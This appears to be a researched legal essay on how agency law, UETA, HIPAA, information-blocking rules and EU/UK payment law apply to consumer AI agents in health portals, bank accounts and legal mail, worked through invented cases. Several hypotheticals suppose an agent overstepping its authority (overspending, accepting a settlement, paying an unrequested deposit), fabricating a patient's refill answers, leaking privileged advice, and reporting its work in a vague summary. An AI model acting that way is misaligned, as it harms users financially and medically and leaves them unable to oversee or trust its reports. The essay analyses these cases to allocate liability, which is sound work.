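# How AI Agents Should Behave in Health Portals, Financial Accounts and Legal Correspondence

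## Why these laws assume a human actor

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as logging in, sending a message or paying a bill, to achieve a goal set by its user. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, but an agent can also send it. Companies now sell agents to the public, who can connect them to places where a mistake is expensive or hard to undo: patient portals (the websites where hospitals and clinics show patients their records), bank accounts, and mailboxes that hold letters from lawyers. A separate body of law governs each, and legislators and judges developed nearly all of it assuming that a human would log in, pay and reply.

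Ruth, an invented user, is recovering from a car accident and seeking compensation from the other driver. Her agent has access to her hospital's patient portal, her bank account and her mailbox, which contains her lawyer's advice and letters from the other driver's insurer. She tells it to keep her medical bills paid and keep up with her paperwork. In one morning it could download her scans, pay her physiotherapist and answer a letter about the claim.

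Public figures give only a rough idea of how many people are in Ruth's position. On October 21, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Some of them may have connected nothing more sensitive than a calendar. In September, OpenAI launched its rival agents, Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whichever accounts the user connects. On December 2, the company extended Dots, which had been limited to subscribers paying $100 a month, to those paying $20, and made them available in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Both European and American rules therefore now apply to the same product.

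### Three ways in

Ruth can give the agent her username and password, which it types into the login page as she would. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so the bank receives a correct password from an unfamiliar machine. The bank can't tell from the password whether Ruth, her agent or a thief is logging in. The password also gives the agent all of Ruth's access, so a login meant for checking a balance may also let it empty the account. Ruth has to change the password to withdraw the agent's access.

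A delegated token is a narrower credential, issued to software for limited acts on a user's behalf, and the user can revoke it without changing the password. Ruth logs in herself and approves a list of permissions (such as reading appointments but not messaging doctors), and the hospital issues the token to the agent. The hospital's records can then distinguish Ruth's visits from the agent's. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that present protocols can establish only that an agent had technical authorization, not what legal authority it acted under or who is responsible for it. They are promoting a registry of their own design, so they have some interest in the gap looking wide, but their basic point seems right. For example, a token that permits payments up to $500 doesn't record that Ruth meant it only for medical bills.

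The institution can also supply the agent, as when a bank puts an assistant inside its own app. The agent is then much easier to identify, because the bank knows which software acted and has set its limits. Loyalty is the harder problem, because the assistant that advises Ruth on overdraft fees belongs to the company that collects them.

### What the law expects of a human agent

Lawyers developed a theory of acting for others long before anyone wrote software to do it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal shows that they agree to have the agent act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests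 first.

Suppose Ruth's helper is her nephew Tom rather than a program. She asks him to keep her medical bills paid, and he pays the physiotherapist $180. He has actual authority, which is the power a principal has granted by words or conduct. The test is whether, when he acted, Tom reasonably believed from what Ruth had conveyed to him that she wanted him to do this. Instructions are always incomplete, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that actual authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. This probably covers Tom if he moves $200 from Ruth's savings so that the payment clears, but probably not if he puts down $6,000 for private surgery because a clinic sent a quotation.

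Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose Ruth writes to the insurer that Tom will negotiate and settle her claim, but privately tells him to take nothing under $20,000. If Tom accepts $12,000, he has broken his instructions, but the insurer didn't know about them, so the settlement very likely binds Ruth. Even if Ruth dismissed Tom, his apparent authority would last for as long as outsiders could reasonably believe he still had authority to act for her.

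DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses two cases about when a company is bound by someone who appears to act for it. In the first, a Mr. Arillotta bought scrap railcars from the railroad CSX, which invoiced $115,757.36, and his check bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, whose only relevant act had been to give him an email address at its domain. The court held that an email address alone was no sign of authority to buy railcars; otherwise, a night watchman with company email could bind the company as its president could. In the second, Thomas Edison's record company secretly limited its agent to hiring singers on conditional pay. The agent hired them on the ordinary unconditional terms, and the company had to honor those terms because no singer had reason to suspect the limit.

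An AI agent in Ruth's own mailbox fits neither pattern well. Apparent authority presupposes that the outsider is aware of the agent. The railroad at least knew that it was dealing with Mr. Arillotta, but an insurer who gets a message from Ruth's address believes that Ruth wrote it, and so forms no belief about anyone's authority to act for her.

A principal can also approve, or ratify, an unauthorized act afterwards. DeMott's *Ratification* defines this as expressing assent to be bound by the act, which then counts as if the agent had held actual authority all along. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If Tom reports only that he has "sorted out the insurer" and Ruth thanks him, she probably hasn't ratified what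 he did. The same would apply if an AI agent sent her a similar one-line summary.

The agent owes duties in return for this power. The American Law Institute lists a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, which includes taking no material benefit from third parties and not using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. It also lists a duty, called obedience in older books, to stay within actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who oversteps is personally liable, which is a large part of why people comply with these duties.

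### Software as a tool

A program in Tom's place would not be an agent in this sense, because agency needs two persons and a program is not one. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, reasons that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. Agency law treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. European law does not supply the missing category either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) observes that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent" and regulates agents as AI systems.

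Whether the law classifies an AI system as an agent or a tool determines who bears the loss when it exceeds its authority. If Tom exceeds his authority as Ruth's agent, and Ruth did nothing to mislead the other party, she can disown the act and leave that party to pursue Tom. She has no such defense if she uses a tool. DeMott holds that a malfunction has the same consequences for the user as the failure of any other device, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it, and expressly rejects the comparison with an employee who goes off on a frolic of his own. The user is therefore more exposed under the tool view, while the other party is more exposed under the agency view because the program has no assets to recover. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reported an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, but suggested that treating agency as a spectrum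 might reconcile the dissenting views, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine as systems become more autonomous.

US legislation on electronic transactions follows the tool view. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Despite the name, the official comments classify an electronic agent as a machine and a tool.

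Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms, and so can an electronic agent and a human being. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts the rule almost word for word. The drafters answer the objection that nobody meant to agree by explaining that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". Under Section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. Anyone may prove the link by any means, including evidence that a security procedure worked.

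Ruth gets less help when something goes wrong. Suppose she types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's automated order page. Section 10 lets her get out of the order if the page gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she notifies the shop promptly, returns or destroys the goods as instructed and has taken no benefit from them. But this covers only errors that individuals make, so if her agent enters the wrong number, she must rely on her contract with the shop and the general law of mistake.

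The 1999 statute was written with simpler programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when stock falls below a set level. Someone chose that level, so the intention behind each order is easy to find. Ruth's intention is harder to trace, because she wrote one sentence in plain English and a model worked out the rest. The National Conference did foresee programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to read the definition accordingly. In its filing to sell shares to the public, which Blycha and colleagues quote, the AI company Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear whether, and when, an agent's actions bind the user, though companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings. Section 14 leaves little doubt that an ordinary purchase the user asked for is binding. The uncertainty mostly concerns acts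 that no user contemplated.

UETA is also limited in scope. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it excludes wills and the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code that govern checks and funds transfers. It can therefore validate Ruth's order for a knee brace, but it doesn't govern the bank transfer that pays for it. A health-care power of attorney will usually fall outside UETA too, because signing one is not a transaction between two parties. Requirements imposed by other laws still apply.

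### Five things a person does at once

Those other laws require several kinds of human action, and a program can substitute for some much better than for others.

Proving identity is the most mechanical of these requirements. Europe's strong customer authentication rule, for instance, requires a payer to show two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something inherent, such as a fingerprint. An agent can hold a password but can't supply a fingerprint of its own. Consent is a different kind of requirement because it depends on what a person understood and agreed to. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires a patient's authorization for some disclosures of medical records, and Ruth's instruction to keep the paperwork moving is a weak basis for sending her psychiatric history to the other driver's insurer.

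Under UETA, an electronic signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, but the law also requires that a person adopt it with the intent to sign. The official comments note that someone may use the same private cryptographic key to sign a document or merely to access a system, and that only the person's intention distinguishes the two. This matters for agents because software that holds the key can perform the same operation in both cases.

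Attesting, or formally vouching that something is true, is harder to delegate. UETA lets notaries work electronically but keeps the rest of notarial law, and in the drafters' example the notary is still in the room with the buyer. Under the Restatement's general rule, when an agent performs an act that nobody may delegate, the principal has not performed it. Ruth could not send Tom or a program to swear to what she saw at the crossroads.

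Keeping a confidence requires restraint in every later message. Ruth's agent reads her lawyer's frank view of the claim and then answers the insurer. No login check could show the bank, the hospital or the lawyer whether the agent will repeat a sentence from the lawyer's letter in its reply to the insurer.

When Ruth sits at the keyboard, the person who knows the password is usually also the person who reads the terms, means to sign, can vouch for the facts and has her own reasons to keep quiet. An institution can therefore check her identity and infer much of the rest, and the rules largely let it do so. This inference is unreliable when an agent is at the keyboard, because the password may be correct even though Ruth is asleep and has never seen the terms.

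Suppose Ruth's agent accepts the insurer's $12,000 and pays the $6,000 surgery deposit the same afternoon. Did she authorize either act, and what would count as evidence that she did? If she did not, does the loss fall on her, her bank, the clinic or the company that built the agent? The answers differ between health care, payments and legal correspondence, and sometimes between two countries for the same payment.

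Tom could be expected to know better and to fear being sued, so the law did not have to address how he would learn to act well, but that question arises for a model. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as they do on people when an agent's decisions are opaque and very fast. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software and propose reading it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Engineers would meet that specification partly by limiting what the agent can reach and partly by training it. In their view, computer science already has tools for keeping an agent within its authority, but its theory of agents has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build both into model training.

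## Health portals: who counts as the patient

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs what covered entities may do with patients' records. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process medical billing data, and almost all health providers. The rule also binds their business associates, the contractors that handle records for them. Ruth's hospital is a covered entity, and the firm hosting its portal is a business associate. Ruth and the company whose agent she chose for herself are neither, so HIPAA affects her agent only indirectly, through the decisions the hospital must make when it receives a request for records.

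### The hospital's decisions

Ruth's request for her own records is the easy case. Under Section 164.524 of the HIPAA regulations, she may inspect and copy nearly everything the hospital uses to make decisions about her, including bills, and she doesn't have to explain why. The main exclusions are psychotherapy notes and material compiled for litigation. A clinician can also refuse access that is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety.

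The hospital has 30 days to respond. In November 2026, HHS published a revised Privacy Rule that cuts this to 15 calendar days, with one possible 30-day extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, so the 30-day deadline applies until mid-July. Hospitals that ignore a valid request risk enforcement under either version. In August, HHS (2026) announced its 55th enforcement action over the right of access, a settlement with the Californian eye-care provider Azul Vision.

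Before it releases anything, the hospital must verify the identity and authority of a requester it doesn't already know (Section 164.514(h)). The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, but HHS said in a 2008 answer that hospitals may rely on professional judgment and industry standards, and then issue login credentials to the person they have verified. In practice, the hospital does most of its checking when it issues the credentials, and afterwards takes a correct password as proof that the same person is logging in.

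Gayed (2026), writing for investors in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, reports that the rewrite bars verification measures that impede access when a less burdensome one is practicable. The regulators were presumably thinking of patients who must fax a utility bill to prove who they are, but the same provision could limit how far a hospital may go in making users prove that a human is using the portal.

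Another person can exercise Ruth's rights as her personal representative. Section 164.502(g) gives this status to someone with legal authority, usually under state law, to make health decisions for her. A health care power of attorney or a court-ordered guardianship would provide that authority. The hospital must treat the representative as the patient, but only in matters the authority covers. HHS's guidance describes, for example, a power of attorney limited to decisions about artificial life support. Its holder can see the records relevant to those decisions but cannot, for instance, authorize the use of the patient's information for marketing. A hospital may refuse to recognize a representative it reasonably believes is abusing or endangering the patient.

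Relatives without such authority have no right to insist on being told about a patient's care. Section 164.510(b) permits a hospital to tell family members, or others involved in the care, what is relevant to their involvement, generally if the patient agrees or doesn't object.

Section 164.508 requires a written authorization for most disclosures unrelated to care, payment or running the hospital. If the other driver's insurer wants Ruth's records, the authorization must describe the information, name who may release it and who may receive it, state a purpose and an expiry date or event, and carry her signature. It must also tell her that she can revoke it and that the recipient may be free to pass the records on. If a personal representative signs for her, the authorization must describe that person's authority to do so. A valid authorization permits the hospital to send the records but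 doesn't require it to.

A patient can require a provider to send a copy of their records to a third party by making a signed request under the HIPAA right of access that identifies the recipient. In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal court limited this right to electronic copies of records held in an electronic health record system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), written before the revised HIPAA regulation appeared, predicted that the revision would bring the regulation into line with that decision.

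The limit should matter less to people who use apps. Under the rewrite, a patient's own right of access includes receiving electronic information through a personal health app, if the hospital can produce it in that form. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) quotes Kristen Valdes, chief executive of the records-connection company b.well, who calls this a "first party request". This means the law treats Ruth as the person collecting her records when she uses an app to do it.

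### Why an agent has no role of its own

An AI agent does not qualify as a personal representative. HIPAA's definition of a "person" covers human beings and legal entities such as companies, and a program is neither. The company that runs the agent is a legal entity, but it would still need authority under state law to make Ruth's health decisions, and an instruction to keep up with the paperwork does not grant that authority. State laws on health care powers of attorney are generally written for the appointment of an adult human.

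The agent is not a relative or friend involved in her care either, and it is a business associate's product only if it works for the hospital. Ruth could name the company as the recipient of a copy of her records, but that would not give the company the power to request more records later or to write to her doctor.

The remaining options are to treat the agent as the patient or as the patient's app. A hospital treats it as the patient, usually without knowing it, when the agent types Ruth's password, and as her app when the agent presents a token that Ruth approved. The app category fits better, and the rewrite now defines it. According to Pennic, a "personal health application" is directed by the consumer and not managed by a covered entity or business associate. Examples include tools in Medicare's app library and apps that let individuals fetch records over TEFCA, the national exchange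 network.

A general-purpose agent that also books flights differs quite a bit from those examples. HHS's original 2021 proposal required that the information be managed by or primarily for the individual, and not primarily for another party such as the app's developer. An agent that fetches Ruth's scans at her request very likely meets that test. The case is much weaker if the developer also mines the scans to sell advertising.

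These rules are about obtaining information, so even a clear answer would leave a gap. A portal also lets a patient send messages, request prescriptions, change an address and sign forms, and HIPAA gives little guidance on whether an app may do any of that in the patient's name.

### Passwords, proxy accounts and apps

A shared password causes the same problems at a hospital as at a bank. The hospital's log will show that Ruth opened her psychiatric history at 3 a.m., even if the agent opened it while looking for a bill. The hospital also can't block the agent without locking Ruth out.

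Many portals offer proxy accounts, which give a relative a separate login to the patient's record. The hospital knows who the proxy is and can restrict what that person sees. *Ensure all patients can access and understand information*, a guide from ONC, the HHS office for health technology, describes how the University of California, San Francisco does this for parents of children aged 12 to 17. The parents can see allergies, immunizations and most laboratory results, and can message the doctor. They can't see the child's medications, list of diagnoses or social history, and the university withholds pregnancy test results in line with California law.

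In 2024, more than half of caregivers offered access to a patient's online record used it, a share that ONC reports had doubled since 2020. But a proxy account belongs to a human chosen by the patient or designated by law. If that human gives the password to an agent, the hospital's log will again name someone other than the one using the account.

App access works differently. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard that divides a record into items such as a test result, an allergy or a prescription, so that computer systems can exchange them. SMART on FHIR adds a standard way for the hospital to issue a delegated token to an app the patient has chosen. The app sends Ruth to the hospital's login page, where she logs in and approves some or all of the categories of information it requests. The app never receives her password. The token is short-lived, but the hospital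 often issues a second credential to renew it.

Federal certification rules require the main record systems to support this. It is plainly better than a password for an agent that only needs to read records, but it has two weaknesses. Permissions cover whole categories of data, so Ruth can usually withhold all her clinical notes but not just the psychiatric ones. The rules also don't require systems to let patients' apps write to records, only read them. An agent requesting a refill may therefore have to use the same web page as Ruth, with her password. The lack of a safer way to act is probably the strongest practical reason people will keep handing over passwords.

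### Can the hospital keep the agent out?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 makes it hard for a cautious hospital to block all software it didn't choose. The Act prohibits information blocking, which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless another law requires them or a regulatory exception applies. The ban covers providers, developers of certified record software and exchange networks. A provider violates it only if the provider knows the practice is unreasonable, whereas a developer is liable if it should have known the practice would interfere. Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and providers can lose some Medicare payments.

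HHS has said that this law can protect agents. Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *ONC Releases New Information Blocking FAQs* (2025) reports an official answer from December 2025 that interfering with automation, including agentic AI, may fall under the information blocking rules. A proposed regulation called HTI-5 would go further by writing this into the definitions. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* quotes the proposed wording, which extends "access" and "use" to automated means "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems." The proposal would also narrow the exceptions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP’s HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* concludes that the proposal and the official answers together would leave fewer circumstances in which a hospital may refuse a request.

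None of this gives agents an unlimited right to log in. In its December answer, HHS said only that the rules "may" apply, and it was addressing interference with automation, not whether a particular patient had authorized a particular program. A hospital can still rely on exceptions for privacy, security and preventing harm if it meets their conditions. A security measure, for example, must respond to a real risk, go no further than that risk requires and apply without discrimination.

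The closest court decision is *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (2025). Real Time used bots to collect nursing-home records for analysis, logging in with credentials the nursing homes had supplied. PointClickCare, which sold the record system, began showing the bots puzzles they could not solve. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order barring this while the case continued. The court thought Real Time would probably prove information blocking, and it was not persuaded by PointClickCare's arguments about security and system performance. Real Time had to sue under state unfair-competition law because the Cures Act gives private parties no right to sue over information blocking.

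The decision helps developers of agents, but the bots in that case worked for nursing homes under contract, while a consumer's agent logs in without advance notice. I can only guess how a court would treat a hospital that refuses agents that use passwords, but it would probably draw this distinction.

A hospital that offers a working FHIR connection and blocks only password logins can argue that it has replaced a dangerous route with a safer one. That argument is good for an agent reading records but weaker for one requesting a refill, because the safer route may not allow refill requests. It is also unclear, though, whether a refill request counts as "use" of health information.

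### After the records leave

Once the hospital has sent Ruth's records to an app she chose, HIPAA no longer protects that copy. HHS has long advised that a hospital is not responsible for what such an app later does with the data, and that it can't refuse to send the data merely because it distrusts the app's security. If the hospital instead supplies the agent, the developer is normally a business associate and HIPAA continues to apply, even if the software is identical.

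The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a personal health record, defined as an electronic record that can draw information from multiple sources and is managed primarily for the individual. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days and must also notify the FTC. If the breach affects 500 or more residents of one state, the company must notify the news media too.

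Under the rule, a "breach" includes a company's own disclosure of health information without the user's authorization, as well as theft by hackers. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company that had shared users' health information with advertising platforms, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The rule seems to clearly cover an AI feature built to gather medical records. It is less clear whether it covers a general agent that happens to keep a few scans on its cloud computer. The rule also applies mostly after a breach has happened, and it gives Ruth none of HIPAA's rights to see or correct what the company holds. Separately, the FTC can use its general power over deceptive practices to pursue a company that breaks its privacy promises.

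Ruth's protection depends partly on where she lives, because some states add protections of their own. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect more health data than a requested service needs, and it lets consumers sue. California's medical confidentiality law treats some businesses that offer software for keeping medical information as health providers.

For most users, the company's own promises matter more day to day. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space within its chatbot, where American users can connect their medical records through Valdes's company, b.well. OpenAI said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there and that users could disconnect their records at any time. Days later, Anthropic announced a similar feature for paying Claude users in the US, which receives records through a company called HealthEx.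 Anthropic also promised to let users choose what to share and not to train models on their health data.

Both companies presented these features as ways to understand records and prepare for appointments, not as substitutes for a doctor. Amazon's primary-care business, One Medical, took a different approach that month. Its assistant works inside the provider's own app, under HIPAA, and can book appointments and help renew prescriptions with the patient's permission, while the independent agents mostly read records. General agents such as Dots make this division less clear, because a user can connect one to a portal without using a dedicated health feature. That user shouldn't assume that the promises made for the health feature also cover the general agent.

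### A daughter's agent in her mother's portal

Suppose Ruth also helps her mother, Helen, who is 79, mentally sharp and tired of passwords. Helen gives Ruth her portal password and asks her to keep an eye on things. Ruth has no power of attorney. She gives the password to her agent and tells it to deal with anything outstanding. The agent finds a psychiatrist's note, an abnormal blood result with no comment from a doctor, a prescription for blood-pressure tablets that is about to run out, and a consent form for a heart procedure.

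The hospital sees a login by Helen. It has probably complied with HIPAA if its verification procedures are reasonable. HIPAA doesn't bind Ruth or the agent's developer. It is less clear whether Helen has agreed to the agent's access, because she gave her daughter access but said nothing about a technology company. If the agent is only Ruth's tool, like a pair of reading glasses, Helen's permission arguably covers it. If it is more like a second helper, the ordinary rule is that Ruth needed Helen's permission to bring one in. There is no settled authority on which view applies to patient portals. Helen could remove most of the doubt by setting up a proxy account for Ruth and approving the agent's access herself.

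The psychiatrist's note is probably not a "psychotherapy note" under HIPAA. That term covers a therapist's notes on what a patient said in counseling, and only if the therapist keeps them separate from the main record. It doesn't cover diagnoses, medications or treatment plans, so these appear in portals like any other entry. HIPAA doesn't stop the agent from opening this note with Helen's password or summarizing it for Ruth. But if Ruth telephoned the hospital, Section 164.510(b) would let the staff tell her only what was relevant to her part in Helen's care, and Helen could object. Using the password bypasses the staff's judgment about what is relevant, so only Helen can say whether Ruth should learn what the note contains.

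The law also lets the agent read the blood result. Because of the information-blocking rules, many hospitals release results as soon as they are ready, though a few states delay certain sensitive findings. The agent may therefore be the first to see that something is wrong, before even a doctor has looked. HIPAA neither requires it to tell Helen before Ruth nor forbids it to guess at a diagnosis.

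The refill request is the easiest of the acts to defend, because a clinician still has to approve it and health care providers already tolerate relatives running errands for patients. HIPAA expressly lets a pharmacist use professional judgment to give a patient's medicine to someone else collecting it. If Helen wants the tablets, requesting them on her behalf is very likely acceptable. But refill forms often ask whether the patient has had side effects or is taking anything new. Those answers have to come from Helen, because a clinician will rely on them as her own account, and an agent that enters "none" to complete the form has made up medical evidence.

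Helen also has to sign the consent form herself. Consent to a procedure is mainly a matter of state law, under which a patient should understand the risks and alternatives before agreeing. Helen has the capacity to do that, so even Ruth can't decide for her. If Helen later lost that capacity and Ruth held a suitable power of attorney, Ruth could consent as her representative, but she would have to make the decision herself. A HIPAA authorization hidden among the same papers, such as permission to share Helen's records with a research company, would also need Helen's signature or that of a representative with authority over the matter.

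The case is harder if Helen has discussed the operation with her surgeon, has decided to go ahead, and asks only for help using the screen. People have long been able to sign ordinary documents by telling someone else to sign for them, and Ruth could probably click the button while Helen watched. If an agent clicked it at Helen's instruction, the signature might also be valid, since the decision and the intent are Helen's. But the hospital's record would look the same if she had never seen the form.

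## Payments in Europe and Britain: consent and authentication

Banks have the same problem as Helen's hospital, because a correct code looks the same in their records whether the customer studied the payment or never saw it. European law deals with this in far more detail than HIPAA does, mainly through the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015. Britain wrote the directive into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 before leaving the EU, and most of those rules still apply.

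Ruth's cousin Clara, also invented, lives in Lyon and wants to visit her. Clara tells her agent to "book a flight under 600 euros", and it finds one for 540.

### One payment, step by step

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it. Clara must consent in the form she agreed with her bank, which usually means completing steps in its app. She may also consent through the merchant or a payment-initiation provider, a licensed firm that sends payment orders to a customer's bank. She can consent once to a series of payments. PSD2 doesn't address whether software can consent for her.

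Article 69 requires Clara to follow the bank's terms, take all reasonable steps to keep her credentials safe, and report loss or misuse without undue delay. Bank terms typically forbid customers to share passwords. According to PSD2's preamble, banks shouldn't use their terms to stop customers from using licensed payment services, but this doesn't apply to an agent whose maker has no license.

Article 97 requires strong customer authentication (SCA), a two-factor identity check. Britain's version of the technical standards, in the FCA Handbook, requires SCA each time a payer accesses their account online, initiates an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The check generates an authentication code.

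For remote payments, a rule called dynamic linking also requires the bank to tell Clara the amount and the payee, and the code must work only for that amount and payee. When the agent reaches the airline's checkout, Clara's phone shows the airline's name and 540 euros, and she approves with her fingerprint. If the fare rises to 548 euros before the purchase goes through, the code becomes invalid and she has to approve again, even though 548 euros is well within what she told the agent to spend.

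If Clara later denies authorizing the payment, Article 72 requires her bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she authorized the payment or was grossly negligent. If the payment was unauthorized, Article 73 requires the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless the bank reasonably suspects fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities. Clara must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

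Article 74 sets the share of an unauthorized payment that she may have to bear:

| Situation | The payer's share |
|---|---|
| Someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login | Up to 50 euros |
| The payer could not have noticed the loss or theft beforehand | Nothing, unless she acted fraudulently |
| The payer broke her Article 69 duties intentionally or with gross negligence | The whole loss |
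| The payer's bank did not require SCA | Nothing, unless she acted fraudulently |

Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness. PSD2's preamble gives the example of keeping credentials beside the card, where anyone could read them. The last row of the table overrides the one above it, so a grossly negligent customer still gets her money back if her bank skipped the check. In Britain the cap is £35, and for most distance purchases the customer is liable for nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

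These limits apply only to unauthorized payments. If Clara authorized a payment and regrets it, she usually has no claim on her bank, so whether she consented often decides the dispute.

### What the code does not prove

Strong customer authentication (SCA) is broadly designed to confirm the payer's identity and their consent to the payment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Consent depends on the payer having seen the amount, and the bank can't assume they have if software supplies the credentials.

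The bank also doesn't know what Clara told her agent. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), lists as an open problem whether payment providers can ensure that payments match the payer's instructions. At present they mostly can't, because instructions like Clara's "under 600 euros" exist only in her conversation with the agent. Even a payment of exactly 540 euros, with a valid code, might buy a nonrefundable ticket for a week when Ruth is away. To notice the mistake, the bank would need a record of the instructions that its systems could read.

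### If the agent pays 640 euros

Now suppose the cheaper fare sells out and the agent buys a ticket for 640 euros. If Clara approved the payment on her phone, the screen showed 640 euros and she consented to that amount. Even if she was half asleep, the payment is authorized and her bank carried it out correctly. Any claim she has is against the company behind the agent or, if the fare allows it, the airline.

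The case is harder if the agent completed the authentication itself. Clara has given it her password and lets it read the codes that her bank texts to her phone. The agent enters both, and the bank receives a valid approval for a payment of 640 euros to that airline. Dynamic linking doesn't help, because it is meant to stop changes to a payment after approval, and nobody changed this one.

Clara can argue that the payment was unauthorized because she consented only to flights under 600 euros. Article 72 supports her only in that a correct login doesn't settle whether she authorized the payment. The bank can reply that she gave consent in the agreed form, using the agent as her tool. It can also argue that by handing over her credentials, she led it to believe that whoever used them acted for her. That argument resembles apparent authority and has the same weakness as in the case of Ruth's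 mailbox, because the bank didn't know that an agent was involved.

Even if the payment was unauthorized, the bank can argue that Clara was grossly negligent. Giving a program both factors defeats the purpose of requiring two, and a court could well agree with the bank, particularly if it had warned her clearly. Clara would then bear the whole loss. If the court found only ordinary carelessness, she would bear at most 50 euros and the bank would bear the rest. She might not owe even the 50 euros, since nobody lost or stole the credentials, and it is debatable whether a program can misappropriate them.

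PSD2 also has no obvious way to separate the 40 euros above Clara's limit from the rest of the payment. The whole payment is either authorized or not, so if she won her claim, she would be entitled to a refund of all 640 euros, less any share of the loss she must bear. She would then probably have to give up the ticket or pay for it. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the general problem as an authorized agent producing an unauthorized outcome, and argues that payment companies need a better account of consent before the technology spreads.

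Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule is written for people who have been deceived. If a fake invoice fools a customer's agent and the customer never sees it, it is unclear whether the customer has been deceived.

### How an agent could pay lawfully

Under current law, the safest method is for Clara to confirm each payment on her bank's own screen. But she must then be available before the fare expires, which makes the agent much less useful. People who receive many confirmation requests also tend to approve them without reading them.

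Exemptions let the bank skip SCA, although Clara must still consent to the payment. For remote payments of up to 30 euros, the bank can skip the check until the payments since the last check exceed 100 euros in total or five in number, depending on which limit it uses. It can also skip the check for payees on a list that Clara has approved with SCA. That exemption sets no maximum amount, so an agent that misreads a trusted dentist's bill of 90 euros as 900 could pay the larger sum without SCA. The exemption for recurring payments requires the same amount and payee each time, so it suits rent but not electricity bills that vary.

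Providers with low fraud rates can also exempt payments they assess as low-risk, up to 500 euros, which is less than Clara's flight costs. Banks have good reason to use all these exemptions cautiously, because a bank that skips SCA generally bears the loss if the payment was unauthorized.

A merchant can sometimes initiate the payment instead, as with many subscriptions. SCA applies when the payer initiates an electronic payment, and European regulators accept that a merchant may charge a stored card without a new check if the customer used SCA to set up the mandate. If the customer didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge is larger than she could reasonably have expected, PSD2 lets her claim a refund within eight weeks of the charge.

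Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchases don't count as merchant-initiated under the Payment Services Regulation, the law the EU is adopting to succeed much of PSD2, though it would be convenient for developers if they did. The test is who triggers the payment, and a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered it. The mandate must also be given to the payee under an agreement with the payer, whereas Clara gave her instruction to her agent. The regulation lifts the SCA requirement only where the payment happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

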